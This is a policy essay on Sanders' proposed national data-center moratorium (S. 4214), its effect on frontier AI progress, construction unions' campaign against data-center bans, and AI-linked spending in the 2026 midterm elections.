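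The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without "comparable" laws. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, says the ban is meant to promote global coordination on AI safety, and mentions "existential risks", a phrase that does not appear in the bill. A country's laws would have to be comparable on jobs, wealth and the environment as well as safety. As the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* points out, no country has such laws, so the bill would at first stop all exports of AI chips. The export ban has no end date, so it could outlast the halt on construction.

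### Would a halt lower catastrophic risk?

The Center for AI Safety, which wants to reduce catastrophic risk, doubts that restrictions on data centers are enough. Its newsletter after the midterms, *AISN #85*, argues that if some states block data centers, companies will build them in others, and that a nationwide ban would push them abroad. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* mentions that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centers in Malaysia and Elon Musk has again suggested putting data centers in space.

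This is a strong objection to a plain moratorium but a weaker one to S. 4214, because of the export ban. Google could still build a data center in Malaysia, but it would struggle to get chips for it. Companies could rent chips already abroad, or buy chips not covered by American export law. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay criticizing the bill, says there is no plausible way to stop data centers from spreading. That may be too pessimistic for the first few years, since few companies can make chips good enough to train frontier models.

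The Center for AI Safety also argues that AI can improve without new data centers. Engineers keep finding more efficient methods, so they can train a better model on the same hardware. The effect of a halt therefore depends on how much recent progress came from more computing power rather than better methods.

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each calculation adds to the model's capability. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, a rough measure of what a developer can achieve. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 each year, or 15 × 15 = 225 over two years. If a law froze training compute, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 over two years.

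If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, effective compute would grow 900 times in two years without a freeze and 36 times with one. The freeze reduces effective compute by a factor of 25 whatever the rate of efficiency growth. But capability tends to rise by a roughly similar step each time effective compute is multiplied by a given amount, so 25 times the compute doesn't make a model 25 times better. A more useful measure of the freeze's effect is how long a developer under it would need to make two years' worth of ordinary progress.

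| Yearly growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute over two years, no freeze | The same, with training compute frozen | Years a frozen developer needs to catch up with two years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 81 times | 3.2 times | 7.5 |
| 3 times | 225 times | 9 times | 4.9 |
| 6 times | 900 times | 36 times | 3.8 |

The rates come from the research group Epoch AI. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) estimates how fast the computing power used to train leading models is growing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency nearly triples each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A factor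 of six is slightly above that range.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or reason for longer. AI could also speed up the search for better methods. But researchers test new methods by running experiments on chips, and some methods are only useful in very large training runs. If chips became scarce, efficiency might grow more slowly than it has so far.

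However, S. 4214 would freeze data-center capacity, which is roughly the number of chips companies have installed, and not training compute. A developer uses some of its chips to train its largest model and the rest for experiments and serving customers. If it went from training on a fifth of its chips for three months to training on three fifths for nine months, it would do 3 × 3 = 9 times as much training without any new chips. If better methods also made training 3 times as efficient each year, its effective compute would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times over two years, compared with 9 times from better methods alone.

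A developer can do this only once, and it would have fewer chips to earn money with. Some developers would no doubt put their customers first. But if many chose training, AI would become scarcer for insurers and other businesses while models in laboratories kept improving. The halt would then do more to protect the clerk's job than to prevent a catastrophe, whereas safety advocates want a compute limit mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

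A halt would probably slow the development of frontier AI, perhaps by a year or several, as long as the export ban held. But it could not prevent a dangerous model, because better methods would reduce the computation needed to train one, and smaller developers could eventually build it. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, well below the thresholds in state laws.

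In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI reject data-center bans for similar reasons. They also object that restricting only American development would weaken the United States. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence directly.

### Buying time and a bargaining position

The best reply is that a halt would give Congress time to pass a law that solves the problem, even if the halt itself doesn't. Even one extra year could be valuable if Congress used it to set up a competent regulator, or if researchers used it to learn how to control stronger models.

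A halt would also make AI companies need Congress to act. They can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they would have to wait until Congress passed a law, so they might accept federal approval of models in exchange for being allowed to build again. They would have a lot to lose by waiting. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by about 9% the day after the midterms as investors considered possible restrictions on data centers, according to the International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

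If Congress had enough votes to halt construction against the industry's wishes, it could presumably just pass the approval law. But a moratorium might be easier to pass, because it appeals to people who have never thought about frontier models. In *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, Giella cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. The bill could turn this opposition into leverage for a safety law. This plan is similar to using anger over job losses, except that most of the anger would be about electricity bills.

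A reader who replied to Asterisk defended S. 4214 as a messaging bill, one that its sponsors don't expect to pass but can organize around. He thought it could help build a coalition and suspected that Sanders cared more about its safety conditions than its labor and environmental ones. Asterisk's essay calls this mix a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tackling so many problems in one bill makes Congress less likely to solve any of them.

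The number of conditions does seem to be a weakness for bargaining. An AI company could probably accept federal approval, and it could pay for its own electricity. But it is hard to see what policy would "prevent job displacement" when employers can already buy capable models. Companies that believed they could never meet the conditions would have no reason to negotiate over them and would instead spend their money on getting the moratorium repealed.

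### If Congress met only the popular conditions

The eight conditions would not bind Congress. A later law can override an earlier one, so a majority that wanted data centers could end the moratorium at any time without passing anything on safety or jobs. The bill names no judge or official who would decide whether Congress had met the conditions.

Hawley has already proposed something close to this. On November 11, 2026, he became the first Republican senator to call for a moratorium on data centers, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. His spokesperson said the moratorium should last until Congress passes "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". Hawley has written bills on AI testing and on job losses, but he didn't make either a condition for lifting the moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national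 data center moratorium?* (2026) describes his call as a reaction to heavy Republican losses in the midterms.

The Democrats who support S. 4214 often stress energy costs and the environment. These were the main reasons House members gave when they gathered outside the Capitol on November 17 to demand a moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained of strain on the grid and dirty air and water. She and her colleagues presumably want the bill's other conditions too, but these are the harms they expected voters to care about.

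Companies could settle such complaints without changing how they develop AI. President Trump had already invited large technology companies to the White House in March to commit to developing their own power generation. If Congress turned that commitment into law, gave towns a veto over new sites, and lifted the halt, many voters and many of the groups that had campaigned for the moratorium would be satisfied. But these changes would give no new protection to a clerk who could lose a job to AI, or to anyone threatened by a dangerous model.

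The result could be worse than no progress. During a two-year halt, methods would become about 9 times more efficient, and companies would save much of the money they had meant to spend on chips. Once they could build again, they would try to return to the old trend, which would take 25 times more training compute. Catching up would take time because large data centers are slow to build. But capabilities could still rise faster than they would have without the halt, giving regulators less time to respond to each new model. Sterri and Skjelbred worry about a similar jump after a ban on deploying AI.

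Members of Congress might also feel they had dealt with AI, as Leicht fears they would after passing a jobs subsidy. The sponsors could reduce this danger by writing the approval system into the moratorium bill, so that the system would already be law when Congress started to negotiate over electricity. They could also let construction resume gradually. But a longer and more detailed bill would be harder to pass and would lose some of the supporters who joined because of their electricity costs.

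### Opponents and progress in Congress

Most lawmakers of both parties rejected the moratorium when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would amount to surrendering to China. Mark Warner, who had written the bill on AI layoff data with Hawley, called the moratorium "idiocy", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). Warner worries enough about AI and jobs to legislate on it, so his reaction suggests that the jobs conditions may not win over moderate Democrats.

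Free-market groups also objected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the bill a "declaration of war on computation". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Reason magazine that data centers can help local economies, citing Loudoun County, Virginia, which used tax revenue from them to cut its car tax. Reason also argued that towns can already keep data centers out, and that a national halt would take the decision away from towns that want them. Construction unions also have a reason to oppose a halt, because their members build the data centers.

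Sanders introduced the Senate bill alone, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez formally introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The same week, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium.

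The Democrats' victory in November improved the bill's chances somewhat. Jim McGovern, one of its original cosponsors in the House, is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Two newly elected members joined him in calling for a moratorium. But S. 4214 and the House version, like Hawley's bills, will lapse when the current Congress ends. President Trump, who has pushed for more data centers, could veto a moratorium passed by the next Congress.

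### Sanders' bill to pause development itself

Sanders has since proposed a pause on frontier development itself. On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they unveiled on September 23. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, discusses the break-in at Hugging Face at length. Sanders said frightening stories about companies losing control of AI were appearing nearly every day.

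The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and approval to release it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). They would also have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. This would close the gap that S. 4214 leaves for models that companies never release. The bill would also forbid using AI to build more advanced AI, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

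Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A strict regulator could probably apply this definition to models already on sale, although Casar insists that nobody is coming to take away ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports a new AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But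 in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and bind only the United States.

Also unlike the moratorium on data centers, the pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, without Congress passing another law. A president who disliked the pause could appoint friendly officials and have them write weak rules quickly.

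The summary of the new bill contains nothing about layoffs, sharing wealth, unions or electricity. Sanders had already put his main proposal for sharing AI's profits into a separate bill in June. He still talks about jobs and catastrophe together. In a December speech, he called AI a "national emergency" and listed job security among the things it threatens. But because the proposals are in separate bills, a member of Congress can now support either the pause or payments to workers without supporting the other.

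## Construction unions against data-center bans

A halt on data-center construction would take work from electricians and pipefitters now, while most of the workers it might protect fear losses that haven't happened yet. Construction unions have therefore campaigned hard against bans, including the federal moratorium that Sanders proposed. Many Democrats who would readily vote against a technology company find it harder to vote against construction workers.

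### Who would lose work, and when

In *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, Hsu (2026) interviewed Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice who earns $43 an hour at a site in Chantilly, Virginia. His hours had just gone up to 60 a week, so with overtime he makes at least $3,000 a week before tax, and he is saving for a home for himself and his seven-year-old daughter. An office worker who fears losing her job to AI in 2029 may have more to lose over her lifetime, but she doesn't know whether it will happen, and stopping one data center in Chantilly would do almost nothing to prevent it.

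Herrera's union is Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which covers the Washington, D.C., area. Close to half of its members' work is at data centers. Members worked about 14 million hours a year a decade ago and 28 million in 2025, according to the local's op-ed in The Iola Register, *Why electricians love data centers. And you should, too*. Experienced electricians there earn $62 an hour, plus $30 in benefits. Data centers have also helped other trades recover from much harder times. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) describes a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that recruited no apprentices for four years while power plants closed around it. It is now putting together a class of more than 200 because companies are building power plants again to supply data centers.

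Data centers account for only 2.3% of US construction spending, according to Census Bureau figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), so a ban would barely affect most roofers or bricklayers. But it could halve the work of a union local like Herrera's.

People who want a compute limit also face the problem that even a mild one can severely reduce construction work, because construction jobs depend on how many data centers companies add each year, not on how many already exist. Suppose a state has 100 data centers and would normally build 20 more this year. If a law allowed only 10, the state would end the year with 110 instead of 120, about 8% fewer, but its builders would lose half their work. If the law allowed none, the state would keep all its existing computing power, but the builders would have only maintenance and upgrades left.

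Office workers are also less likely to have anyone lobbying for them. Bloomberg Law reports that about 11% of construction workers belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 5.9% of other private-sector workers. Electricians' unions have political directors and legislative staff.

### The campaign against bans

In May 2026 the IBEW sent its members a memo asking them to "mobilize now" and urge Congress to oppose any ban on building data centers. It had already given them a toolkit for contacting their representatives. Electricians care because between 45% and 70% of the cost of building a typical data center goes to electrical subcontractors, according to IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026). The union's legislative director said that its list of principles on data centers drew more responses from Congress than anything the union had sent before.

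The IBEW has about 900,000 members according to Bloomberg Law, or over 700,000 according to Labor Notes' *New Caucus Powers Up In the Electrical Workers*. In *We Can't Slow Down*, the union's president, Cooper, says that its construction membership is the largest ever and that the union is growing faster than at any time in the last half-century.

The union does want rules for data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists the union's demands as labor agreements with fair wages and local hiring, registered apprenticeships, and bidding rules that favor contractors who treat workers well. The IBEW also says data centers should pay their fair share of energy costs. But unions have opposed some measures much milder than a ban. Levy reports that they worked against a proposal in Illinois to make data centers supply their own energy, and against ending a sales tax exemption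 in Virginia. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told him that unions won't promote "anything that would impede data center development".

They also turn up in person. Don Slaiman, Local 26's political coordinator, spends hours at council meetings, where he calls data centers "cash registers" because of the taxes they pay. Levy found that at some packed meetings elsewhere, union representatives were the only people to speak in favor of a project. But a woman in Joliet, Illinois, complained to her city council that union members had bullied people on their way in.

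### The agreements with AI companies

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) is a federation of 14 unions, including the IBEW, with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to expand apprenticeships and support union jobs on AI projects. The announcement (NABTU 2026) also promises "constructive engagement" on policy development and "project entitlement" (getting official permission to build). OpenAI agreed to support a nonprofit that NABTU helped create to bring people into construction apprenticeships.

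The first site under this partnership is The Barn, a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, that Oracle and OpenAI will use. NABTU's April announcement, *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026), says all 14 unions will build it under a single labor agreement. The next day, Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026) reported that the unions also had a deal with Microsoft. In August, NABTU reached agreements with the investment firm BlackRock, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock signs a deal with labour unions for AI construction jobs*, and with Meta, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026).

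The companies get skilled workers, who are in short supply, and support for their projects. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, told Axios that towns are more comfortable with a project when respected local people speak up for it. His chief of staff told Bloomberg Law that it is "helpful to have us in the room".

Some unions have since gone further and joined a campaign that AI companies help fund. In September, five construction unions, including the IBEW and the pipefitters, formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and Blackstone's data center company QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance will spend millions of dollars in seven states, starting with Texas, Georgia, Ohio and others where it hopes to head off moratoriums in 2027. It offers state officials standards for data centers as an alternative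 to moratoriums.

Mark McManus, president of the pipefitters' union, defended these friendships to Levy by saying that if his union refused to build data centers on principle, "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right about a boycott, since non-union contractors could take over the work. But a moratorium would bind those contractors too, so his argument isn't a reason for unions to oppose one.

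The share of the work that non-union firms already do is uncertain. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, suggested after a survey in late 2025 that data centers probably resemble other commercial construction, which is roughly one-third union. The pipefitters say they have members on over 90% of data center projects, and Slaiman says Local 26 builds 97% of the data centers in its area. These figures could all be right. A project counts toward the pipefitters' 90% if it employs one union pipefitting crew, even if most of the other workers on the site are non-union, and northern Virginia is more heavily unionized than the national average for this kind of work.

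### Construction and permanent jobs at one campus

Oracle (2026) expects its data center, the Barn, to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs, more than 450 permanent jobs on site, and more than 1,500 jobs across the county "to support the project". By these figures, there would be more than five temporary construction jobs for each permanent job on site.

That ratio understates the importance of the permanent jobs, which should last much longer than the construction jobs. By late August 2026, more than 1,800 tradespeople were on site and the crews had worked a million hours, according to Related Companies' *Related Digital, Oracle, Walbridge, Blackstone and Labor Leaders Celebrate One Million (Union)* (2026). At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 500 years of full-time work, which 450 permanent employees would do in a little over a year. If construction employed 2,500 people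 full-time for two years, the permanent staff would need about 11 years to do as much work.

But most of the people who built the campus won't get those permanent jobs. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026) lists the permanent roles as data center technicians, facilities engineers, security guards and logistics staff. Some electricians will stay on to maintain the equipment, and the rest will need work at another campus. McGarvey rejects the idea that data center construction jobs are temporary, and he may be right for workers who move from one site to the next, as long as companies keep starting new projects.

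Pitcock, an Oracle executive, also claims that a site typically employs more than a thousand people once it is running, and that Oracle expects to hire nearly 8,000 across four states. The 450 on-site jobs at The Barn are less than half his typical figure. He may be counting some of the county-wide jobs, or expecting other campuses to be much larger. All these numbers are forecasts by companies that want public support. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* is much more critical, citing an Indiana and Michigan utility's finding that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. It also says that well-paid construction jobs often go to workers who travel from project to project.

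Local unions disagree about whether the bargain is worth it. The Huron Valley Area Labor Federation is the AFL-CIO's regional body for four Michigan counties, including Washtenaw, where The Barn stands. In July it called for a moratorium on new large data centers, according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026). Its president, Ian Robinson, accepted that construction creates union jobs, but said most of the 22,000 workers it represents work in other industries, get nothing from the construction, and "sure as hell pay the cost".

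### What the other unions want

Jacobin describes the split as one between blue-collar and white-collar workers. The gains from construction do divide along that line, but support for a ban does so much less.

At the April event with Sanders, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Wilkins, in *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, describes the leaders there as united and says they renewed Sanders' call for a pause. But Bloomberg Law found that only two of the roughly half-dozen leaders explicitly supported a slowdown. They came from National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants, whose members don't work in offices. The nurses' union endorsed the data center moratorium, but the flight attendants' union had not formally done so.

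Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers also stood with Sanders that day, but later said her union did not support a moratorium. She said it wanted "protections and safeguards" and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. One of her union's affiliates, which represents professors, had endorsed the bill. So the building trades firmly oppose a halt, while most other large unions want rules on how employers use AI and would rather not fight the building trades over construction.

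Shuler has to hold these unions together. She told reporters in April that people were presenting "a false choice" between workers and communities, when policy could benefit both. In June the AFL-CIO's convention adopted a resolution taking a similar position, in which it demanded union labor on data centers, fair payment for energy and water, and guardrails on AI at work. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short.

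A compute limit does force a choice, however. A data center can pay for its own power and employ only union members, which would satisfy the AFL-CIO's resolution, and still be used to train a model that nobody can control. Safety advocates who want fewer chips need to prevent some construction, regardless of its labor standards.

### Lerner's case for joining the opposition

Stephen Lerner, an organizer on the Justice for Janitors campaign in the 1980s and 1990s, thinks the building trades have misjudged their interests. In *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), published in Portside a week after the midterms, he argues that unions grow when they are part of a larger movement, and that the revolt against data centers is one of the largest movements in recent history. He adds that unions that side with technology billionaires will look like allies of the enemy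 when the public turns on those billionaires.

His more original argument is that data-center work could weaken the construction unions themselves. After the Second World War, about 80% of American construction workers belonged to unions, most of them under contracts that covered whole areas of work. Only 11% do now. Unions increasingly rely on agreements for single large projects, which attract their members with the best pay, so ordinary work goes to non-union firms. Lerner says this happened in Washington in the 1970s and 1980s, when building the Metro absorbed union workers and other construction in the area became non-union faster. If every union electrician in Virginia is working at a data center, a non-union contractor will wire the new school, and the union may not get that work back when the boom ends.

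This justifies worrying about the boom more than it justifies a ban. Local 26 took on 600 apprentices in 2025, so it is training new electricians as well as moving existing ones to data centers, and it could use the money and members it gains from that work to win back ordinary jobs. A moratorium would immediately bring on the bust that Lerner fears. He would presumably reply that the bust is coming anyway and that it's better to face it with the public on labor's side. Whether he is right depends on how long companies keep building, which neither he nor the IBEW knows.

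Lerner is mainly concerned with who holds power. He mentions in passing that some researchers see AI as a threat to humanity, but his case doesn't depend on their being right. Some electricians also have doubts, according to *Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*, but the IBEW's leaders have shown no sign of changing course.

### Maine and New York

By August 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Maine's bill got the furthest that spring. Unions supported it when it was a Democratic bill to study possible restrictions on data centers, but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban on new facilities, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Jason Shedlock, who leads the state's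 building trades council, complained that the bill had become a "partisan litmus test" for Democrats. The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

*Labor Unions Shape State Data Center Policy Debates* (2026), from the sheet metal contractors' association SMACNA, lists Maine among states where unions influenced or helped defeat restrictions. The order of events fits that claim but doesn't prove it, since Mills could have had reasons unrelated to the unions. The more useful lesson is probably that the unions were willing to support a study and turned against the bill only when it threatened to stop construction.

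On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that stopped new permits for hyperscale (very large) data centers until the state writes rules for them. MultiState says the halt lasts one year. Contractors protested the same day. *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (Thibault, 2026) quotes one industry expert as saying the order "sends a hell of a message".

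In Maine the unions could lobby committees, individual legislators and the governor, whereas in New York only the governor had to agree. An executive order is therefore the easier way to get a halt that unions oppose. But Hochul or a successor could cancel the order without a vote, and unions and contractors will have a year to lobby over the rules that replace it. If those rules require union labor and clean power, the building trades could easily end up supporting them. Safety advocates could also ask for the rules to make owners report how many AI chips they install, which would not stop anyone from building.

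### Could a bargain win over the building trades?

Construction unions had a similar fight over climate policy. In 2012 the Laborers' union left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, because other members opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which the Laborers wanted to build. Later laws gave construction workers a stake in climate policy. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the developer of a large solar farm could claim a tax credit worth 30% of the project's cost if it paid prevailing wages (roughly the usual local rate for the trade) and employed apprentices. Otherwise the credit was 6%. On a $100 million project, meeting both conditions added $24 million to the credit.

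Several states have considered similar conditions for data centers. MultiState describes a Michigan bill that would deny special electricity rates to any data center built without prevailing wages, registered apprentices and a union agreement, and a Minnesota bill that would attach a wage condition to tax breaks. These bills would do nothing to reduce the number of data centers, and would give unions even more reason to want them by making them better for construction workers.

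The climate bargain worked because pipefitters could build something else. Under a compute limit they would build less, because there is no "clean" data center that provides the same jobs without adding computing power. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the AFL-CIO eventually found a way to handle climate change, but that AI feels more direct because "the actual technology is the threat" to some of its members' jobs.

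Still, a bargain is possible in theory if the limit allows some construction. A law could reduce total construction but give union members a larger share of it. If they now do one-third of the work, a law that halved construction but reserved all of it for union labor would raise their work from one-third to one-half of today's total, a 50% increase. If construction fell by two-thirds and all of it were reserved for them, they would have as much work as they do now.

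| Total construction, compared with today | Union share | Union work, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | One-third | 100% |
| 50% | All | 150% |
| 33% | All | 100% |
| 0% | All | 0% |

The plan has some problems. Local 26 says it already builds 97% of its area's data centers, so it could gain almost nothing from a larger share and would lose nearly half its data center work if construction halved. Non-union contractors and the politicians they support would fight the law. The one-third estimate could also be wrong, and if the true union share is already one-half, the unions would only break even when construction halved. A complete moratorium would leave no work to share, so the unions can't bargain over one as they might over a quota.

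Governments could also pay for other construction that the same electricians can work on, such as hospitals, housing and transmission lines. But in April 2026, companies were spending about $50 billion a year on data center construction. Replacing all of it would take that much public money every year, and probably more, since many new power plants are also being built because of data centers. Union leaders might not trust the offer either, especially if their locals had trained apprentices for solar and wind work before Congress voted in 2025 to phase out the tax credits for it early.

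Safety advocates would have an easier time with policies that leave construction alone. A limit on the size of training runs would not directly stop anyone from building a data center, since companies also need data centers to serve customers. Requiring tests before a model's release would affect construction even less. Companies might build somewhat less if such rules reduced their profits, but electricians would find it hard to connect this to their paychecks. Construction unions could stay neutral on these measures, as most Hollywood unions did on SB 1047.

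NABTU's partnership with OpenAI makes that less certain, because it covers policy development as well as apprenticeships, and OpenAI could ask the federation to help oppose a limit on AI training. But the federation's members have little to gain from helping. Safety advocates could start small, for example by asking Michigan's building trades council whether it would object to inspectors counting the chips at The Barn after its members finish the wiring.

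## What the 2026 midterm elections showed

Construction unions defended data centers all year at council meetings and in legislatures. On November 3, 2026, voters voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot that raised the issue. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and several candidates with heavy backing from the AI industry lost. The results were good for people who want AI regulated, but most of the evidence is about data centers and little of it about jobs.

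### Who spent money on AI, and for whom

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of advertising on whatever issues voters cared about. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes ads about economic opportunity and immigration that might not mention AI.

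Safety advocates set up a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates of both parties who want binding rules for frontier AI. Its Democratic arm is called Jobs and Democracy. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and that the company barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's gift can pay for policy work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

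Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' union. A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together |
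|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Binding rules for frontier AI | Make the industry's money a liability for candidates |
| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic and its staff | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors |
| Result | 41 of 48 candidates won | 10 of 17 candidates won | All 10 targets lost |

The win counts for the two large networks come from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, written when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled. They are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. It lost all three of the close general-election races that Gage lists for it. The most expensive was South Carolina's Senate race, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, according to Stan (2026), in *AI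 super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

Gage gives the populist groups 11 wins out of 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups attacked him, so they had ten targets. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had a 90% chance of losing anyway, all nine would lose about 39% of the time, and more often if a national swing moved the races together. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting the woman who beat him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

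### Why the spending totals differ

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, according to the story carried by NDTV Profit, and Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Together, the two networks would have spent more than $117 million, but Gage puts the total for all AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, based on a tracker run by Transformer. That total includes $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety and populist groups. Stan cites a total of $79 million from a different tracker.

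The trackers use Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings and mainly count independent expenditures, meaning money spent urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. This leaves out a lot of political spending. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, which isn't a federal race. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can also run issue ads and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed.

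Announcements of money raised are an even less reliable guide to spending. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had claimed $125 million for 2025, when its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to other parts of the network, and some may be pledges, which donors can withdraw.

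Even the reported spending on Graham ranges from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, depending on the date of the count and whether it includes Building the Future, a newer super PAC with close links to the network. Committees had until December 3 to file their post-election reports, so all totals from early November are provisional.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The industry's best result came in June, before most of the campaign, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, came second in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million on this contest, or 42% of their primary spending.

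Bores's race is the main counterexample to the claim that opposing AI regulation loses elections. He had written one of the country's few laws on frontier AI, and his side had nearly twice as much money from AI groups as the other side. A state legislator considering a similar bill could reasonably conclude that it might end her career. The threat would deter her even if voters in her district liked the bill, because the ads against her could be about something else.

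But Manhattan's Democrats didn't reject AI safety, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on it, according to Stan. Leading the Future's attack may also have made Bores, a little-known candidate, famous. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But Calvin wasn't neutral, because Encode had campaigned for Bores's law, and $15 million of friendly advertising could also explain why Bores rose.

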